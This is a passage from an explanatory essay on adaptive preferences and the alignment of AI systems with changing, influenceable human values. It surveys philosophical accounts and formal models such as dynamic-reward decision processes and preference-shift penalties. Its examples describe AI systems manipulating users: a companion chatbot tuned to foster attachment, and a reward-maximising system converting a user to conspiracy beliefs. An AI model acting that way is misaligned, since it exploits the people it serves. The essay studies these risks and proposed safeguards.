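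An influence can be unconscious without being covert. Mira may not know why she feels better, but her contentment doesn't depend on her ignorance. She could read a book on hedonic adaptation and be just as content the next morning. The unplanned part of her adjustment therefore passes Colburn's test, though Elster's distinction had left it in doubt. If she had instead come to believe that walking is overrated, she might give up that belief after reading the same book.

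The result for Tomas depends on the trick. If the chatbot tells him it was lonely without him, and this works only because he half believes it, the influence is covert. If he knows exactly how the company tunes it and enjoys the evenings just as much, it isn't. This could be checked by explaining the tuning to some users and seeing whether their attachment lasts. It also means that a company could pass this part of the test by publishing its methods, provided they still worked. (Colburn claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, and he leaves open whether it requires anything more.)

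Colburn went further in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015). He called preferences without covert explanations *authentic*, and held that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference is authentic. If so, Tomas's contentment with a covertly induced taste would be no evidence that the taste is good for him.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner had already objected to the earlier paper in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), arguing that Colburn fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. In support of Bruckner, suppose a mother secretly pays a classmate to be friendly to her shy son, and by the time the money stops, the boy has come to like company. The scheme could only have worked in secret, yet his liking for company seems to be good evidence of what he values.

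Colburn could answer that the boy's enjoyment now explains the liking. That seems right, but it makes the original deception much less important, and Tomas could say the same about his chatbot. *Beyond History* discusses Mele's argument that full autonomy also requires people to be autonomous in continuing to hold an attitude, which most historical theories neglect. If Tomas learned everything and kept the chatbot for reasons of his own, he would be autonomous in keeping the taste even though he wasn't autonomous in acquiring it.

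Another process test depends on injustice rather than secrecy. The philosopher David Enoch argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice helped cause them. Mira stopped playing tennis because of an accident. If she has also lost interest in plays because the theatre never installed a lift, then by Enoch's standard her indifference to plays deserves less trust than her indifference to tennis, even if the two feel exactly the same to her and she endorses both.

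### Preferences about being changed

Christman, Colburn and Enoch each apply one standard to everyone. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, also consider each person's own preferences about how their preferences change. Drawing on Colburn, they reject manipulation and induced addiction but accept learning and character planning. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

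If a rule against hidden influence is a preference-change preference, it should protect only people who have that preference, and some people don't mind hidden influence. If it protects them anyway, it is an ordinary ethical rule, and nobody needs to ask them. Franklin and colleagues make a related point that the conditions philosophers attach to a person's "true" preferences, such as full information, calm and enough time to think, are also meta-preferences. Some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, and might not accept how a calmer version of themselves would judge their lives.

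Ashton and Franklin sort likes and dislikes by whether the person is glad to have them. Their four categories are below, with examples from Mira and Tomas.

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel that way | *Righteous pleasure*: Mira loves Scrabble and is pleased that she does | *Righteous hatred*: Mira can't stand being pitied and thinks she is right |
| Sorry to feel that way | *Guilty pleasure*: Tomas enjoys the chatbot and wishes he didn't | *Guilty hatred*: Tomas finds his friends' parties dull and is ashamed of it |

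They then point out that people can be sorry to have a taste without wanting to lose it. Tomas may be embarrassed by his evenings with the chatbot but not want to give them up, just as many people are embarrassed by the television they watch. Ashton and Franklin use the term *conative preferences* for preferences about one's future preferences. A standard example in psychology is the introverted professor who makes himself outgoing because he wants to teach well.

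In their view, a system would wrong Tomas if it changed his tastes against his conative preferences. It would also wrong him if it stopped him from changing in a way he wanted, for instance by offering him the chatbot every evening while he was trying to take an interest in people again. An observer who knew only that Tomas disliked his own contentment wouldn't know whether he wanted help with it.

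Ashton and Franklin also disagree with Colburn about disclosure. They hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and understand how it works. The company that publishes its methods would therefore pass Colburn's covertness test, but it might still fail theirs if Tomas had never given permission.

### Asking first

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask whether they were comfortable with that change before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which let viewers avoid films that might upset them, although a rating describes a film's content and leaves viewers to guess its effect. The system could also show people what it has inferred about them, so that someone wrongly classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could explain that they watched them on only one unusual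 weekend.

Consent of this kind requires a prediction, and it matters a great deal what the prediction covers. Suppose each conversation with the chatbot removes a thousandth of whatever wish Tomas still has to see his friends. If the chatbot warned him of this every evening, he would very likely carry on every evening, since a thousandth is nothing. Over two years of daily conversations, the remaining fraction is

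$$0.999^{730}\approx 0.48$$

so he would have agreed, one evening at a time, to lose about half of it. He might have refused if someone had described the whole two years at the start. But nobody could have described them with much confidence, because the outcome also depended on his job, his friends and how often he chose to log in.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to make such predictions before a system goes into use. The method trains a model on records of earlier users' behaviour and uses it to estimate how a new recommender would shift people's preferences. This might well show that users like Tomas end up spending less time with other people. But for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, behaviour alone can't show whether those users came to value other people less or just got into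 a habit.

There isn't much evidence from real platforms either. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), researchers have limited access to companies' data, can follow users only for short periods and struggle to reproduce results, so they often study these feedback loops in simulations. Informed consent may be easier in Mira's case. Nobody could have asked for her consent to the injury, but a doctor could have told her in the first month how other people with the same injury felt five years on, and asked whether she wanted help to feel as they did.

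*What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, simulates recommender users who have meta-preferences, or wishes about their own tastes. The users could send corrective feedback about the tastes they were trying to acquire, and the recommender added this to its estimate of what they liked. The thesis measured how much the users' preferences changed and whether they changed in the direction the users wanted. They did change in that direction, but the recommendations became less accurate. This is to be expected, since a person who wants to like documentaries will still mostly click on comedies for a while.

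The thesis also reports strong homogenising effects on both the recommendations and the users' preferences, and doesn't present the mechanism as a complete solution. The simulation shows that a recommender can move simulated users towards a goal that a programmer has written for them. Real users would have to know which preferences they wanted to have, and Tomas may never have thought about that.

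### Glad of the result

If nobody asked people in advance whether they approved of a change, we can still ask them afterwards. The shy boy is now forty, and his mother finally tells him that she secretly paid the classmate. He is taken aback for a day or two, then says he is glad she did it. He may approve of the secret payments, or only of having friends. If he means only that his life turned out well, his approval adds little to the contentment it was supposed to check.

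One could try to tell whether someone endorses a process or only its outcome by imagining that the same process had a different outcome. Suppose his mother had used the same method to make him lose interest in music because she thought it a waste of time. If he would object to that, he was pleased with the result but doesn't really endorse the method. Similarly, Tomas may say he doesn't care that the company tuned the chatbot to hold his attention, but find he would care very much if the same tuning had made him lose interest in his sister.

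Some people would still sincerely endorse how they were changed. Christman thought that for any process one might call a violation of autonomy, he could imagine a person who autonomously wanted their choices formed that way. He would count such a person as governing themselves by unconventional means. In a footnote, Colburn considers someone who has failed to change their own character and turns to an expert in covert influence. The techniques would be hidden from them, but they would know they had decided to use them, and Colburn treats this as character planning. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting seems to be a fair example, and it is hard to see anything objectionable in it.

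The smoker, however, decided beforehand. If people approve of a change only afterwards, the process that changed them may also have produced their approval. The philosopher Robert Young had proposed that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman replied in a footnote that strong enough conditioning could make them identify with it even then. This worry seems far-fetched for Mira, since a spinal injury would not condition her to approve of its effects. It is less far-fetched for Tomas, whose chatbot talks to him every day and could easily mention how much happier he has become.

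### Which of two values is wiser?

One can also ask people about changes in somebody else rather than in themselves. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) did this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three awkward requests that someone might make of ChatGPT, such as a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. It steered them away from slogans and towards what they themselves pay attention to in such choices, and summarised the answer on a "values card".

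GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. In one, the narrator used to believe in discipline, felt worn out by it, and realised while chatting about astronomy that curiosity was a better route to the same sense of achievement. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers used "wiser" to mean that the new value makes clear what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop.

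Among participants, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the 89 percent as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. These aren't the same, since a person can think their value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the winner.

A larger difficulty is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. It would be easy to write a story in which Tomas used to think friendship meant turning up to things, then realised he had always wanted someone to listen. It would be just as easy to write one in which he goes back to his friends. The single loop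 suggests that people don't accept every story, but a better check would be to show one group each change and another group its reverse.

Much of Mira's adjustment falls outside the method. The researchers distinguish a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which a person comes to care about something else. Moving from tennis to Scrabble is a shift in focus, and nobody would call it wiser or less wise.

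Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have since generalised the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They want AI systems and institutions to distinguish people who have reconsidered what matters, and would endorse the change on further reflection, from people whose values have drifted under pressure or manipulation. They doubt that meta-preferences can do this alone, because any attempt to correct preferences relies on outside judgements, such as what counts as full information. They suggest also examining the content of the change, and count a new value as an improvement if, from the person's own point of view, it addresses an error or omission in the old one. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

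It does at least give an observer something definite to discuss with Mira and Tomas. Mira may once have thought that independence meant never needing help, and now think that it includes choosing whose help to accept. She can say what her old value left out. Tomas may say that his old idea of friendship left out being listened to at three in the morning. But his new one leaves out the friends who might want him to listen to them, and he may agree as soon as somebody mentions it.

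## Judging a change from the earlier or uninfluenced self

If the chatbot may have produced Tomas's approval of it, an observer could judge the change from a *vantage point*, a state of mind from which to judge it, that the chatbot hasn't affected. This could be that of Tomas two years ago, before he used the app, or of a hypothetical Tomas who lived through the same two years without it. The observer can't ask either of them, so they need either an old record of what Tomas wanted or a prediction of what he would have come to want.

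People sometimes defer to an earlier self. Someone who gives friends their car keys at the start of a party wants those friends to refuse if they ask for the keys back at midnight. But hardly any forty-year-olds want their parents to hold them to what they wanted at fifteen. A machine needs some way to tell these cases apart, so that it respects the request about the keys without enforcing the teenager's wishes.

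### A reward function that can change

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually describe its task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

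$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the outside world, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible cognitive state of the person, including their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. $R_\theta$ gives the scores a person in that state would assign. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action. The AI's actions can therefore change the person's standards as well as the outside world.

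Hedonic adaptation fits easily into this model. Two years ago, Tomas might have scored a Friday evening alone with a chatbot at −5, and today he might score the same evening at +5. The model keeps both scores. If no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by the scores of every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which state's scores to use.

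Carroll and colleagues take $R_\theta$ to be whatever the best available technique would learn from a person in state $\theta$, so it includes moods and biases along with values. It leaves out most of what the endorsement tests were about, because people can score only actions and events, and can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Tomas can give the chatbot's flattery a low score, but he can't directly score losing interest in his friends. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that letting people score such changes might capture meta-preferences better.

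### Why momentary approval favours influence

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the material, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

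Suppose the system adds up the score Bob gives each step at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call the *real-time reward*. Bob starts in his natural state, and the interaction lasts $H$ steps. Doing nothing throughout earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one, so the total is

$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200$$

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influencing Bob scores 0. Over three steps, influence scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. So over these longer periods, the system does best by converting Bob at once and keeping him converted, even though he strongly objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over long periods implicitly pursue this objective.

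If natural Bob scored the prospect lower than −100 to reflect how much he hated it, and lower still for a longer interaction, influenced Bob could raise his own scores to match, and the two would go on outbidding each other forever. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which is far from obvious.

The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove that it arises more generally when there are two cognitive states and the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average score per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose that life with friends, including the quarrels, averages 5 for Tomas, and contented evenings with a chatbot would average 6. Over enough evenings, the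 difference outweighs any amount of unhappiness during the change.

Planning less far ahead would have saved Bob, but a system that considers only the next step has an incentive to offer clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later.

### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. This table shows the five that bear most directly on adaptation. Under each objective, the AI maximises the expected value of the sum shown, where $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$, and steps run from 0 to $H-1$.

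| Objective | Sum to maximise | Whose scores count |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person as they are at each step |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | The person as they are at the end |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The person as they were at the start |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$ | The person as they would have been at each step if the AI had done nothing |
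| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | The person in whichever state $\theta^*$ the designer trusts |

Final reward resembles an endorsement test that asks people only after they have changed. It is even worse for Bob than real-time reward, because influencing him increases the reward after a single step. The converted Bob looks back and gives his own conversion a score of 100, and his earlier objection is not counted.

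Initial reward gives the result most people would want for Bob if the system first meets him in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him the material, and if he recovered, the system would convert him back. This is *lock-in*, which fixes a person's present preferences so that later changes of mind no longer count. Asking Bob again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would probably ask to stay one.

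Carroll and colleagues show a different fault with the "writer's curse", a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Judged by the reward function Derek has at the start, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though, as a poet, he would score his life at −10 at every step.

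The example shows that a system which serves only the earlier self can still have a reason to change the person. Derek wants to be a poet, but living as one would destroy that ambition, so the assistant can satisfy it only by changing him. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem, because without the assistant Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, and the assistant would act on that wish. Under final reward, the best policy is for the assistant to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, so that he wants to be a poet again and approves of all the poetry he hated writing.

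Real-time reward, which was so bad for Bob, would leave Derek alone. A designer might therefore prefer privileged reward, which allows a choice of the right self for each case. That self could be natural Bob, or the calm, fully informed version of a person whom some philosophers would consult. But the model doesn't specify which self to choose, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example about exercise.

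Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired and objects. Her scores and the rules by which she moves between states are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with the energised Diana and the natural Bob. But any general rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so following it means either converting Bob or leaving Diana tired and scrolling.

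Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine their values. Similarly, a designer who knows every score each version of the person would give still needs a normative assumption to choose between them. Mira and Tomas could easily have matching scores, since each has an earlier self who would have dreaded the present life and a present self who likes it.

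Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing. The AI may follow a policy $\pi$ only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as the policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ by the standards of state $\theta$. The AI must pick a passing policy such that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

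This rule protects both Bob and Derek, but it also leaves Diana on the sofa, because her tired self has a veto. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. This is more likely because the reachable selves include any self that some policy could produce. For example, a manipulative chatbot might convince Tomas that his sister was plotting against him. The version of Tomas who believed this could veto a good assistant's suggestion that he call her, even if nobody ever built the chatbot.

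### Adaptation that the earlier self has already undergone

An earlier self can correct an adapted feeling only if somebody recorded what that self wanted before the adaptation began. In practice $\theta_0$ is the state the person was in when the system first measured it. The earlier calculation supposed that each daily conversation removed a thousandth of Tomas's wish to see his friends. If a new assistant first asks about his values after one year, the wish has already shrunk to

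$$0.999^{365}\approx 0.69$$

of its original strength. An assistant that then used initial reward would protect him from further loss, but it would treat the weakened wish as the whole of it. If it met him only now, it would defend his contentment against any renewed interest in people.

Old messages and calendars might help reconstruct what the earlier Tomas wanted. They would show that he used to accept invitations, which is some evidence, though he may have accepted out of politeness. It would have been better to ask him at the time, but people rarely know in advance which of their wishes are about to fade.

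Natural-shifts reward doesn't need such an old record in principle, because the comparison is with the person's *baseline*, the course their preferences would have taken without the influence being judged. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence. An AI system influences a person if their cognitive states are likely to develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

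By that definition, nothing influenced Mira, because her misery lifted without any AI system. Her contentment therefore belongs to the baseline, and an assistant that maximised natural-shifts reward would adopt it. That may well be right for Mira, but the same assistant would also adopt the calm of Frederick and Loewenstein's prisoner and help Sen's hungry people enjoy their small mercies. The comparison separates changes an AI system caused from those it didn't, but it doesn't show whether either kind hid a real loss.

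Relying on the judgment of Mira's earlier self would remove the effect of her adaptation, but an assistant that served the Mira of the first week in hospital would go on treating her injury as a catastrophe for the rest of her life. It might search for experimental cures when she wanted it to find her a Scrabble tournament.

Even for Tomas, the baseline is hard to define. "Without the chatbot" could mean that he never bought a phone, that he downloaded a rival company's chatbot, or that this one was less flattering. If his friends were having children and moving to the suburbs, he might have stopped missing them anyway. In that case the uninfluenced Tomas would be just as content as the real one, and the baseline would provide no correction.

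### Estimating what would have happened

Some of the same researchers had already tried to build such comparisons into a recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* defines "safe shifts" as changes in taste that a designer is fairly willing to trust, and treats large departures from them as suspect. The crudest safe shift is no change from a user's initial tastes. The other is a "natural" shift, which would ideally be how tastes develop in a person who can see everything on offer and fully controls the process. Nobody can observe such a person, so the study substitutes a user whose recommender picks items at random.

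The researchers then trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the items that users chose:

$$\hat r_t(u_t)+\hat r_t(u_0)+\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's current tastes, $u_0$ is their initial tastes, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is the tastes they would have had by then with random recommendations. The terms correspond closely to real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. Adding them together keeps any single one from determining the result.

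The users were simulated. Some tastes made them more predictable, and therefore easier to please, so a recommender that planned ahead had a reason to move them towards those tastes. The average totals over an interaction were as follows:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
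| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead and maximises all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored highest when judged by the tastes it had given its users, but slightly below zero when judged by their original tastes. Adding the other two scores largely fixed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe that loss as slight, but it is about 30 percent, and a company might disagree.

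The recommender was trained to maximise these measures, so its high scores aren't surprising. A more encouraging result came from a version trained on a model of the users, which was fitted to their past choices without data on their tastes. This version's three scores added up to about 15.5, against 16.1 for the version trained directly on the simulated users. However, the researchers built into the model how tastes lead to choices. With real people, that would be another normative assumption, and the researchers note that it would be difficult to get right.

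Users who received random items also drifted, towards the opposite end of the range from the one the trained recommenders favoured, so the random recommender was not neutral either. A random selection of films could conceivably stand in for having no recommender, but it's hard to say what a random companion chatbot would be.

Armstrong faced the same difficulty in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, where he wanted a machine to use the values a person would develop, not only their present ones. In his example, someone who has never thought about liposuction will turn against it if the first description they read begins "lazy people can cheat by", but will approve if it begins "efficient people can optimise by". A machine that only predicted the person's future opinion could therefore determine that opinion by choosing which description they read first.

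He therefore restricted the prediction to futures in which the person forms a view on the matter and their values develop "naturally", without undue influence from the machine. The machine averages the strength of each value across those futures, with some discount for time. He was willing to include even impossible futures, such as one in which someone becomes slim without any of the benefits they expected from it. This would help to show whether they wanted slimness for itself.

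Armstrong said that the exact definition of these futures was vitally important and that he had not yet established it. Adaptation raises a further problem, because he counts the method's ability to pick up predictable changes of mind as an advantage. His dieter is committed to self-discipline now but will foreseeably give up and learn to accept their weaknesses, so the machine gives the commitment a low weight from the start. Grief also fades predictably, so in Mira's first month a machine following this method would foresee her contentment and begin to discount her wish to walk while she still felt it acutely. The restriction to natural development wouldn't prevent this, because no machine would have rigged anything.

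### Giving each self a share

All these proposals give some version of the person the final word or, in the case of the veto, give it to everyone at once. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person who makes a decision does so on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as the head of a collective decides for its members. The value of a possible life should then be a weighted average of the values that each self in that life would give it:

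$$U=\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$$

where $U_i$ is the value according to self $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies this to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that make one option more likely without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein held that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later questioned this test because a nudge can change the values people use to judge it. Pettigrew describes a case in which the test fails even if it requires people's approval both before and after the nudge.

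Each case concerns someone deciding whether to adopt a child. If they don't adopt, their values stay as they were.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood beforehand and still prefers it afterwards, so a nudge towards adoption would pass both times. But adopting makes them think much less of their whole life, whereas without a child they would have lived with a mild regret. Pettigrew supposes that the present self gets three quarters of the weight. Parenthood is then worth

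$$\tfrac34\times128+\tfrac14\times12=99$$

which is less than the 120 for staying child-free. The nudge is therefore illegitimate, and this seems a better answer than double approval gave. An averaging rule of this kind could also spare Derek his career in poetry, if the poet's misery counted for enough.

For the happy parent, the same weights give parenthood 38 and the child-free life 12, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge them to adopt. He had earlier called the same nudge apparently illegitimate, partly because it would change the person's ends. The present self would need more than 29/30 of the weight to block it. An intensely pleased future self can therefore outweigh almost any other self. This is uncomfortably close to what happened to Bob. If a chatbot could make Tomas ecstatic, his earlier dread of becoming attached to it would hardly matter.

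Much therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew thinks people must give every self at least some weight, though a self whose values they find morally abhorrent can lose its claim. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve extra weight, and people may give less to future selves who seem alien to them. In the book, Aneri is choosing whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but would come to value police work at 10 if she did it. If we ignore her past selves, she should join the police only if her present self has less than 5/7 of the weight.

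Tomas's choice has the same form. Liking a chatbot does not make him abhorrent, so his present self would get some weight whether the liking came from long reflection or from a company's experiments on its users. Nothing in the weighted average itself depends on how a self came about. The scores must also be on a common scale, and Pettigrew compares averaging scores from different scales to averaging temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He proposes ways to set a common scale, but adaptation makes this harder, since a contented person's 80 out of 100 may only reflect a lower standard for an 80.

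### Limiting how far a person moves

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They consider Carroll and colleagues' veto rule too conservative because doing nothing always passes it and may often be the only option that does. They would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being within several limits. They call these limits meta-preferences, although in the formal model they are conditions on the system rather than wishes that each user expresses.

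One limit concerns what they call reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the end of it. Then

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures the person's dissatisfaction in retrospect. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate. The vantage point is the final self, however adapted. Tomas passes because he is content, and so does Bob the conspiracy theorist. (A system rewarded for such endorsement might also set out to produce it.)

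The protection against unwanted adaptation has to come from a separate limit on influence. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_\theta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every }t$$

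Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is a budget for the total divergence, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the divergence at any one time. Suppose Tomas's interest in his friends would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the chatbot, but falls by a quarter of a point each month with it. After two years the gap is 6 points, and the monthly gaps add up to 75. With a cap of 1 point, the gap would exceed the cap in the fifth month, when Tomas would still have most of his interest.

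Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits the size of the gap. This is an improvement for slow adaptation, because a speed limit of one point a month would have let Tomas drift all the way down. The formula also compares averages, which is less helpful, because a chatbot that was equally likely to make its user clingy or reclusive could leave the average unchanged.

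The two limits handle the earlier examples fairly well. The cap on influence can protect Bob, and Derek's misery as a poet would count against his assistant under reflective endorsement. A cap that allows modest influence might even leave room for Diana's trainer. But Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that the baseline should vary with the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would have done. By analogy, an app that helped Mira to adjust might be compared with a good rehabilitation counsellor, rather than penalised for each day of misery it spared her.

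They also admit that a baseline of no intervention, though suitable for limiting manipulation, is insufficient when a person's existing course already contains structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. They say that preserving the person's agency may then require intervention. Mira, who lost interest in plays because a theatre failed to install a lift, is a milder case. An assistant that revived her interest by telling her about an accessible theatre across town would use up some of its influence budget, whereas never mentioning plays again would use none. A designer could choose a different baseline for her, but because Mira has no complaint, someone else would first have to notice the harm.

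## The objection that endorsement adapts too

Most of the corrections described so far rely at some point on the person's own approval, such as whether Tomas wishes he missed his friends, whether he objects to how the company tuned the chatbot, or whether an earlier version of him would have objected. Since the 1980s, several feminist philosophers have argued that the circumstances that produce a feeling can also produce the approval that is supposed to correct it. If two years with a chatbot could make Tomas stop missing his friends, they could also make him stop minding that he doesn't. An observer who asked him about both might then mistake the agreement between his answers for confirmation.

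Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that asking about still higher levels of desire can't guarantee that a choice is truly the person's own, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too.

### The homemaker's discontent

Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986) describes a woman who believes she should put the care of her home and family above all else, and who judges her other desires by this principle. But the work is a burden and her position is insecure, and she keeps wanting a way out.

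On Frankfurt's account, the woman's principle that women should stay at home determines which desires are truly hers, so her discontent resembles the unwilling addict's craving. Friedman thought this could be backwards. Girls who grow up where everyone holds this principle learn it early, as a standard for judging themselves. The woman's highest standards may therefore be the most thoroughly socialised part of her, and her discontent may come from a part that her upbringing never reshaped. As Droege explains in *Life as an Adjunct* (2008), Friedman's remedy is to check desires and principles against each other, giving priority to neither. If her discontent continues, she has reason to revise the principle, and she acts autonomously when she does.

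Armstrong's formulas have the opposite effect. Suppose her wish for a different life has a weight of 4, her satisfaction with home 2, and her principle 3. Under his 2019 rule, the principle lowers the weight of the wish to 1 and raises that of the satisfaction to 5. A machine that used these numbers would help her become a more contented homemaker.

Discontent isn't always the better guide, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives an example from the philosopher Paul Benson. An eighteen-year-old student does well in her courses and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. The fashion industry taught her to feel this way, and she would do better to trust a principle that looks don't matter much, if she had one. Friedman's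 two-way checking allows for both women, but it provides no way to decide whether the feeling or the principle should give way.

Sometimes perhaps neither should. Droege was an adjunct, a university teacher without a permanent post, and had chosen that life so that she could put her family first. She had thought hard about the choice and endorsed it, and she often felt rotten about it. She concluded that she really did hold both values, and she blamed much of the conflict on the pay gap between women and men and on the inflexibility of academic jobs. (She also notes that theories like Frankfurt's may not need so strict a ranking of desires, and points to a defence that Christman published in 1987.)

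Friedman's argument weakens one correction for Tomas without supplying another. Unlike the homemaker, he no longer feels discontent. At most he might feel an occasional pang, such as when a friend posts wedding photographs and he realises that he wasn't there. If he then tells himself that he has outgrown these people, Armstrong's rule could let that opinion cancel the pang. An observer who followed Friedman would still treat the pang as evidence and ask where the opinion came from.

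### When every level agrees

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, a woman in India who stayed for years with a physically abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something a wife had to put up with once she had left her own family and depended on her husband's. She still felt distress, but her opinion of whether she could expect anything better had adapted, and people draw on such opinions when they decide which of their feelings to endorse. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti eventually left and developed very firm views about her bodily integrity.

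In other cases, no distress remains either. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) discusses a young woman in a highly conservative society who eats too little so that her husband and sons can have more than they need. The case comes from the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, who drew on reports by another philosopher, Serene Khader. Enoch supposes that the woman identifies with this preference completely and has no desire at any level that conflicts with it.

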